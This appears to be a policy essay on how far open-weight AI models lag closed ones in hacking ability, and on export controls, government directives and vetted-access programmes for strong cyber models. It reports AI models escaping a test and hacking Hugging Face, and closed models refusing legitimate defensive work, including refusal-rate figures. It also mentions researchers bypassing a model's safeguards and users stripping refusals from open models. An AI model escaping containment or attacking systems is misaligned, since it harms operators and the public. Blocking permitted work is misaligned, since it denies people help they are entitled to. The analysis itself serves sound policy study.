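The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together before the weights came out and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged to be probably the strongest open-weight hacking model at its release, but remained well behind the best closed models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the engine Chrome uses to run web pages' code into working attacks. The best closed models achieved the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the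 target, for 20 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

However, Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts at The Last Ones. AISI had reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, so Kimi K3 matched that first success in less than four months. The best closed models completed the range in six or seven of ten attempts. The length of the lag therefore depends on whether one measures first success or reliable success.

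An unreliable model may be good enough for a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, seven attempts would give a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, failed attempts can alert the defenders. Ten trials are also too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and it could be below 1% or above 40%. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if given initial access. They called their results preliminary because the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. They also tested the closed models with safeguards disabled, so the gap they measured is a gap in ability. A member of the public who asked the closed models for such help would face safeguards that Kimi K3 did not apply in these tests.

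### Later open models

In September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Andrew Fasano and others at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 shared Mythos Preview's strong ability to build complete attacks on software without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open rivals as dangerous, but the research organisation Epoch AI estimates a similar lag. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3's score on Epoch's index of hacking ability matches the best closed models' score from six to seven months earlier.

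Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to avoid extending what freely available models could do. The removal seems to have had a modest effect, judging by Moonshot's own figures, which Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks on a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version of the new model trained with that material included solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the improvement. Much of hacking skill is presumably ordinary programming skill, which a developer wants to keep.

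The most recent official test is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), which compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5, then at the frontier of closed models, in June, about four months before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released and five months before its weights became public. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the ability available for anyone to download had risen.

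AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two on one of the new ranges, a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine. Both models can therefore complete the attack, but a difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to show that either is better at it. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) puts the cost of a successful run at about $42.

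Neither model could complete AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which has stricter security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had reported a week earlier, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that these two newer closed models from OpenAI solved it in every run they completed, with their safeguards disabled. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will be able to solve Zero Energy in the first half of 2027.

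### General ability

Epoch AI also tracks general ability, with an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025 it estimated the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months, and in May 2026 it estimated four months for the year so far. The general lag grew slightly over a period in which AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank. However, the two organisations use different tasks and dates, and a one-month change is well within the error of this kind of measurement.

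That error can be large for a single model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, with a margin of error from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days later. Some of the error probably shifts all the models' scores in the same direction, which would make the comparison less uncertain than it looks. Still, a lag of "four months" for any one model is a rough figure, and averages over several models are more reliable.

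### Do open models fall further behind on long tasks?

The measured lags may be too short, because open models might do well on tests but badly on sustained work. AISI's July results suggest this, since GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short tasks and by almost seven on The Last Ones. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, connects this with a common impression in the industry that open models can look strong but handle unfamiliar problems less well than closed models. He suspects that Kimi K3's developers tuned it to popular benchmarks, and that this somewhat weakened its performance elsewhere.

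The lag on long tasks is probably a better guide than the lag on short tasks to how soon an open model will give non-experts substantial help. An expert can use a model that is good only at short tasks, because they can connect the pieces and fix an attempt that goes wrong. A non-expert needs a model that can do the work from start to finish, or at least detect when something has gone wrong.

The evidence for a longer lag on such tasks is fairly limited, though. AISI gives the ranges less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular describes a set of long tasks on which every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early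 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. But Irregular found the best closed models clearly more reliable than Kimi K3 at sustaining a long operation and recovering from setbacks.

Since then, Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched a closed model from June on three long and better-defended ranges. The lag was no longer than the one AISI found on short tasks in July. Open models may need another few months to become reliable at long tasks, but nothing in these results suggests they need years. Anyone planning defences against amateurs could reasonably assume a delay only slightly longer than the headline figures.

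### Copying, theft and better tools

A developer can catch up without repeating the leader's research. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is cheaper than discovering how to get such answers independently, and the developer needs only an ordinary customer's access. A company that offers a closed model to the public therefore helps its competitors to some degree, even if it keeps the weights secure.

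Distillation may not pass on every skill equally. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that the results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit the allegation. K3 was strong in general but weak at building attacks on software. One hypothesis is that closed models refuse to produce such attacks, so a rival cannot collect examples to learn from. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking. The weakness seems to have been short-lived, since Moonshot reported progress three months later. Refusals may keep a skill from being copied for a while, but a developer can still teach its model that skill by other means.

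Theft of a model's weights would remove the delay. If the thieves published the weights, even amateurs would have the model at once. A policy that relies on a delay of several months therefore also relies on a few companies keeping their weights secure for that long.

Models can also become more capable after their release without any change to their weights. Arthur Goemans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, call such improvements non-model gains and distinguish three kinds in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026).

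Inference gains come from letting a model do more computation on each problem, for example by writing longer reasoning or combining many attempts. With one such technique, a small open model from the Qwen family performed about as well as o3-mini, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

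Systems gains come from the software built around a model, such as tools it can operate or a setup in which several copies divide up the work. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such system to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Designing such a system takes skill, but once someone publishes the design, others can copy it for free. Help from experts can therefore reach people with no expertise, even if no new model comes out.

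Asset gains come from combining a model with something its developer never had, such as classified data or specialised equipment. These gains matter less for misuse by amateurs, because few people have such assets and most of those people work for governments.

Non-model gains weaken the assumption that a developer can test a model before release and know what it will be able to do. A developer may find that a model falls short of a dangerous threshold, publish the weights, and learn a year later that a new tool has pushed it past that threshold. By then it would be too late to add safeguards or withdraw the model. Toner's fear about models already in circulation might also come true this way, and there could be little or no warning because the change would not come with a model release.

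Goemans and colleagues point out that non-model gains raise the level of ability that people can get from widely available models, so more people can reach a dangerous outcome even if the best achievable result doesn't change. They also discuss an objection. The most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the model still sets the limit and that clever software can't make up for a weak one. They accept that the model remains important, but for a fixed capability, the relevant measure is the ability that widely available models provide.

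### After the delay ends

Z.ai's release of the GLM-5.3 weights gave observers a first chance to see what happens when a much-feared capability becomes freely available. More than a month later, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that little had changed, judging by the public evidence. He concluded that even an accidental open release of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. October then brought many critical security flaws and reported break-ins. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" had been the right word.

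His observation is evidence against the most extreme predictions, but it can't show what would have happened in April. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before similarly capable models were widely available. If the following months were calmer than people had feared, that head start may be one reason. Victims can also take a long time to discover a break-in, so the first month or two after a release tend to look quieter than they were.

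### The missing measurement for biology

No comparable estimate of the lag seems to exist for biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. A test on a cyber range can run overnight and gives a clear result. The equivalent for biology would be a laboratory trial with novices, which testers would have to repeat for each open model they compared.

General ability is a rough proxy for skill in biology. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, o3 scores 147.3 and Claude Opus 4 scores 143.4. Both are from the same generation as the best models in most of Active Site's trial. Kimi K2.6, which anyone has been able to download since April 2026, scores 151.6. If skill in biology rises with general ability, open models already offer at least as much help as the trial tested, and the safeguards on closed models no longer keep that help from anyone determined to get it.

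Open models could still lag further behind in biology than this suggests. Leaving hazardous biological data out of training harms the product less than leaving out data on hacking, because most customers want a model that can program and few want one that knows how to handle dangerous viruses. But society might need the extra time, since some biological defences, such as new vaccines and the factories to make them, can take much longer to prepare than a software fix.

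It is also unclear when the buffer for biology began. If the danger already existed when Anthropic took precautions with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a buffer as short as the one for hacking would have run out before the end of that year.

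## What export controls and limits on releasing models can still achieve

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a government that wants to delay misuse has to act before then or control something other than the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The candidates are the chips for training, the weights of closed models, the decision to publish, and the companies that host models or rent out computers. Most controls at these points affect non-experts only indirectly, by delaying the organisations from which they would eventually get a capable model.

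### Chip exports

A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips to train but only a few to run (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). Chip controls therefore help against misuse by non-experts only by slowing the companies that might publish a dangerous model.

The delay may be short. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fastest rate, controls that doubled what a developer pays for computing power would delay it by only about two months.

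Developers also evade the controls. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an article from a Washington think tank, accuses Chinese companies of smuggling American-designed chips and of using chips in overseas data centres. Until recently, Chinese companies that needed a US licence to buy advanced chips could still rent them in a third country.

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to limit such rentals. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts. The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk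 that buyers will pass chips on. American-owned customers in those five countries are exempt.

"A lot" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing capacity, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Under the rules of January 2025, a chip with 4,800 units counted as advanced, so the threshold equals 2,500 chips of that minimum strength, or fewer stronger ones. The threshold could hamper a large training run, but it is far above what anyone needs to run a finished model. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold may still change.

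Moonshot released Kimi K3 almost four years after the first American controls on AI chips, so the controls have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing strong models. They may still have delayed those models, but nobody knows how far behind the frontier Moonshot would be if it could buy any chip it wanted.

### The weight control of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, the US issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained its first export control on AI models themselves. According to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025), a company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations. The Commerce Department would normally approve transfers to companies from a group of close allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, and refuse the rest.

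Export controls on model weights restrict companies that obey the law, for instance when they want to put a copy of a model in a foreign data centre. They delay foreign governments and businesses that would otherwise receive the weights by agreement. They don't stop thieves or amateurs who use a chatbot, because neither group applies for a licence.

The rule did not cover published weights because US export regulations generally do not apply to published software and information. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* cites the same exemption as the reason most open-source software needs no export license. The rule did cover a model that a company built on an open one, but only if the company added a great deal of further training.

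The rule's coverage of closed models also depended on open ones, because it exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced published model. If a developer anywhere published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. This makes some sense, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one that anybody can download. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers can train a closed model that is more dangerous than every open one but uses little enough computation to be exempt.

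The rule never had any effect, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, that it would not enforce it. In November 2026 the Bureau formally repealed most of the rule, including the control on weights. The United States therefore no longer has a general export control written for model weights, although in June 2026 Commerce showed it was willing to use older powers against particular models.

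### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's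 note to clients, calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

According to a Reuters report in Dawn, Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows Commerce to control emerging technologies essential to national security. A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards prompted the action.

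Lawyers questioned whether the Act reached that far. An export usually means sending something abroad, but users of a closed model never receive its weights. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted in Gizmodo, argued that using a model online does not count as an export. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process the law requires, and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities.

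Company staff and officials met almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

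Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter the company trained, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to let government testers examine any future model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, before broad release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious misuse and weaknesses in safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

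Anthropic describes these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell which ones the government demanded. But Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. The government therefore got a promise of early access to one company's models, although no statute requires developers to provide it.

### The dispute over motive

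*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials and the company gave different accounts of why this happened. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the weakness, and that the administration acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Other officials said they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate.

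Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could already do everything it exposed. In later tests, Anthropic found that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could match what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. According to Fortune (2026), the company made a similar argument in calls before the letter arrived, but officials still said the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a threat.

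Some people suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme security hawkishness.

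Public information does not settle the matter. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests that officials were worried about models with strong hacking abilities in general. But the order's legal basis was foreign military intelligence, while the public argument was about a flaw in safeguards that a user of any nationality might exploit. If the flaw was the real concern, an order based on citizenship was an odd way to address it.

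The directive was poorly suited to preventing misuse by non-experts. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a hospital in Britain. Politicians in France and the United Kingdom concluded that their countries should depend less on American AI. If they act on that, more developers will be able to build strong models, and any of them could decide to publish one. The directive also could not restrict developers other than Anthropic. By November, anybody could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

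### The American response to Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3 weights on 27 July raised the question of whether governments should restrict open models directly. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already raised the possibility of sanctioning Moonshot and of adding it to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot buy certain American goods without a licence. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes other ideas, including an emergency order against commercial dealings with Chinese models and a ban on using them in government systems.

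The officials' main complaint was distillation, which Moonshot denied. That complaint is about intellectual property, so a remedy designed for it would do nothing about an equally dangerous model that a company developed independently.

Sanctions might still discourage a developer from publishing its next model, since it could lose customers and suppliers. They are much less useful once the weights are public. American companies would probably obey a ban on Kimi K3, but someone planning a crime has no reason to, and copies would remain available abroad.

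In an open letter, 179 AI companies asked the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. A break-in earlier that month had shown one reason defenders value these models. OpenAI models had escaped from a test and hacked the hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards could not distinguish its requests from an attacker's. It then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it said such work would usually take days.

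Anthropic did not sign the letter. It said it opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted action to stop companies in authoritarian states from copying American models. It also wanted safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Testing has support from people who disagree about China. The Just Security article proposes that the United States test all highly capable models for cyber and biological dangers and for loss of control, and allow only those that pass into the American market. CNAS also wants tests, but combines them with measures to hold back Chinese developers. It cites government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. For an open-weight model, refusals matter less than capabilities, because users can remove the refusals.

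The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 showed that testing models before publication is practical, at least on a small scale. But a condition on market access only influences a developer that wants American customers. If testers find a new danger after publication, the government can order companies to stop using the model but can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded. To limit misuse, testing has to happen before the developer releases the weights, and the United States cannot compel a developer in Beijing to wait.

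None of the main proposals for such a system has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, counted three major frontier AI bills in Congress as of 4 December, including one that would require approval before the release of an advanced model. In August, CNAS described Washington as still weighing restrictions on Chinese models. The November Commerce rule affects which chips Chinese developers can use, but not who may download their models.

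### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has more power than the American one over whether Chinese companies publish their weights. It already screens models before developers offer them to the public in China, but the screening concerns the content a model produces, including politically sensitive material. In July, Uren noted reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on open-weight models, and thought the government was unlikely to stay comfortable with companies publishing ever more powerful models whose safeguards anyone could remove.

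On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

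The offer of simpler licensing suggests that Beijing wants some say over new open releases, even if it intends to allow most of them. The draft does not seem to have discouraged open releases much so far, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Both American and Chinese export rules exempt what is already public, which includes any model that an amateur could download.

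### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

Some control is still possible after a model is published, because someone has to store and run it. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which is too large for an ordinary laptop to run. A non-expert will probably use a version hosted by a company, or rent chips from a cloud provider. The hosting company can filter requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can.

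A duty to do so would therefore reach some amateurs whom export licences do not. It would not stop people from using providers in countries without such a duty, and people with some technical skill could still rent bare machines and run the model without a filter. It would also weaken each year, as models small enough for a home computer catch up with today's large ones.

Existing American duties on cloud companies and data centres deal with large customers and their nationality, so someone who rents a few chips for a day to run a downloaded model would attract no attention. Guidance in the AI Diffusion Rule told cloud companies to be wary of customers from outside the allied group who were training very large models, and to ask whether they planned to export those models. The rule of November 2026 makes data centres find out who ultimately owns their customers.

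Barnett wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage these buyers to use the cloud instead, so that chips stay in a few large data centres that governments can track. This would also make a duty to look for misuse more effective, since fewer people would own hardware that can run a strong model unmonitored.

### Safer ways to publish a model

Developers can reduce the danger of open release mainly by publishing models in stages and by leaving hazardous material out of the training data.

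In a tiered release, selected testers or ordinary customers use the model for some time before the developer publishes the weights. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, when it published increasingly large versions over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. Recent intervals have been much shorter. Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3 and about a month with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A month is long enough to run a set of cyber tests and fix some urgent software flaws, but a laboratory trial with novices takes far longer. Competition also discourages waiting, because if a developer holds back its weights for half a year, a rival may publish something better first. A tiered release also does not protect against new tools that make a model more dangerous after its weights are out.

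Filtering training data lasts longer, because a model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge for users to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered out text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about these threats and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. They also held up much better than models with ordinary safeguards when the researchers tried to teach them the missing material using up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

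But the filtered models could still use hazardous information when a user supplied it. They were also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many, and a model that size may be able to use the rest of its knowledge of biology to work out some of what its developer filtered out.

Filtering looks more useful against misuse by non-experts than these limits suggest, because a novice may not know what is missing. An expert can find the missing papers and judge whether the model has understood them. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that filtering works less well against hacking. It also helps only if every developer near the frontier does it, because otherwise a non-expert can choose an unfiltered model.

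### Barnett's case for acting early

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments should act before they have proof of danger, because they may be unable to act afterwards. The argument holds whether or not they ought to restrict AI today, because they might one day want to, and some developments would permanently take away the option.

Barnett identifies 15 such developments and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Some would be fairly easy to reverse. For example, governments that refuse inspections can change their minds. Five would be almost impossible to reverse, including further progress in algorithms, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, and the release of its weights. Even a developer that regretted training such a model could not prove that it had deleted every copy, because normal training leaves many copies on different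 machines.

Nobody knows in advance where the point of no return lies, because it is unclear how many untracked chips would be too many or what a model will be able to do once it is trained. A government that waits for a clear signal may therefore get it too late. Barnett recommends steps that would be useful later and that he considers fairly cheap now. Governments would find out where AI chips are, require new ones to report their location, keep chip production in few places, and develop ways to check what data centres are doing. Developers would have to report their models' abilities and any incidents. The United States and China would start exchanging information to build the trust that mutual inspections require.

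The argument is strong for irreversible steps such as publication. It gives less guidance on misuse by non-experts, because Barnett is mostly concerned with future systems that could cause a catastrophe or help build another system that could. The plan would let people keep running today's models, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous. Withholding an ability is possible only while no open model has it, so if an open model can already guide a novice through a serious attack, it is too late to withhold that ability.

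Also, the burden is light only during the preparations. Once in force, the restraint Barnett has in mind would ban training above a set amount of computation and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Without limits on research, the ban would have to cover smaller and smaller projects as algorithms improved. People who distrust governments with such powers can point to June 2026, when Commerce shut down a widely used model within hours, under a law whose application to AI was doubtful.

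### The encryption precedent

Sceptics can also point to a failed attempt to control software. Until the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption, which keeps messages secret from anyone without the key, as a weapon. Companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, so web browsers came in a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everybody else.

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. Supporters of PGP printed its source code as a book, since the export rules did not restrict books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the program. American companies complained that foreign competitors were selling encryption that they themselves could not export. The government moved most encryption to milder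 export rules in 1996 and lifted most of the remaining restrictions in 2000.

Published encryption software is still under US export control unless it meets certain conditions, according to the current regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules. For publicly available source code, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires only an emailed notice. The government can therefore change the exemption for published material. It made an exception for encryption and could make one for model weights. But its legal authority over the encryption program PGP did not help it retrieve the copies.

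The controls also did damage that outlasted them. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak encryption designed for export in the 1990s, which exposed their visitors, including Americans, to eavesdropping. A government that made legal AI models worse at security work might similarly harm defenders for years, while attackers used other tools.

Governments have more influence over who builds frontier models than they had over who wrote encryption software, because one good programmer could write PGP on a home computer and nobody can train a frontier model that way. The possible harms also differ. Encryption mostly protects people, and the main harm from its spread was that the police could read fewer messages, but if a model could help a novice start an epidemic, delaying its spread by even a few months might justify controls with considerable drawbacks.

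Export controls on encryption affected ordinary people for most of a decade, because most users abroad accepted whatever encryption came with their browser. Some people who might misuse AI are probably similar, and would give up if the convenient services refused them. Someone committed enough to spend months preparing an attack probably wouldn't, because finding and running an open model would be one of the easier steps.

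## Controlling who may use the strongest models

As long as the best closed models are ahead of every open one, their developers can decide who uses the strongest models and for what. Controlled access means offering a model, or some of its abilities, only to vetted users and monitoring their use. In practice, developers give the public a version with certain abilities withheld and give a less restricted version to professionals who pass a check.

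Few amateurs would apply for the less restricted version, but offering it lets developers be stricter with everyone else, including amateurs. A hospital's security team and a criminal may ask a model the same question about the same software, and a developer with only one version has to help both or refuse both.

### From testing to suspension

The process starts with tests of what a new model can do with its safeguards off, since somebody may find a way past them. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests this way. OpenAI compares such results with thresholds set in advance. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking ability but below "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed a newer model, Astra, in early August because tests had found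 critical hacking ability.

Tests can miss an ability if the testers use the model poorly or if better tools appear later. They can also lead a developer to restrict an ability that open models already offer, so the developer also needs to know what open models can do.

The developer then decides which requests to restrict. Restricting too few helps attackers, while restricting too many blocks students, doctors and programmers. When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter mostly stops innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 security questions comes from an attacker, and that a filter stops 99% of attackers' questions and 1% of everyone else's. Out of a million questions, it would stop 99 from attackers and about 10,000 from legitimate users. Real safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Axios reports that many defenders face high refusal rates, and OpenAI's *Life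 Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Identity checks help because they let a developer relax the filter for people who ask such questions for their work.

Applicants must show who they are and why they need the model. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. A firm that wants to simulate attacks needs further evidence, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable link to an organisation and a research purpose that fits its mission.

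These checks sometimes turn away people they should approve. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher complains of being rejected after passing the identity check, although Anthropic had approved them instantly. This is only one complaint, so it can't show how common the problem is.

Approving the wrong person is more dangerous. A passport doesn't show what someone intends, and someone else can gain access to an honest employee's account. A non-expert would probably find it easier to steal an approved account than to pass as a professional attack-testing team. OpenAI has therefore required hardware security keys for individual accounts in its cyber programme since September, and Anthropic requires background checks and company-controlled devices at its higher levels.

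Both companies offer several levels of access for security work:

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Simulated attacks that the system's owner has authorised |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
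| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Most defensive work, using general-purpose models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Advanced research on flaws and simulated attacks, using specialised models |

The access levels can differ greatly in what the model will do. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking work under normal safeguards and 2% with Blue access, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red access, complied with 95%. For this kind of work, approving the wrong person therefore matters far more at the Red level than at Blue.

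A developer can also give people the results of a model's work without letting them use the model. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to submit their own code for Mythos 5 to scan. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask the model for anything else, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains. This arrangement requires less trust in the customer, provided Anthropic can tell whether customers own the code they submit.

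Approved users still need monitoring. An authorised test and a real attack can look identical, so a reviewer has to know which systems the customer may test. Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Automated systems flag suspicious activity and people review the flags. Some customers are exempt from data retention, which leaves Anthropic with less to examine if something goes wrong.

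A company that finds misuse can suspend the account. OpenAI's biology customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end their access without a refund. Quick suspension limits the damage from a real attacker, but a mistaken suspension could leave a security team without its tools during a break-in. A banned user can go to another company, so suspensions are more effective when developers share what they learn, as Anthropic did publicly in its September threat report.

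### Project Glasswing and the value of a head start

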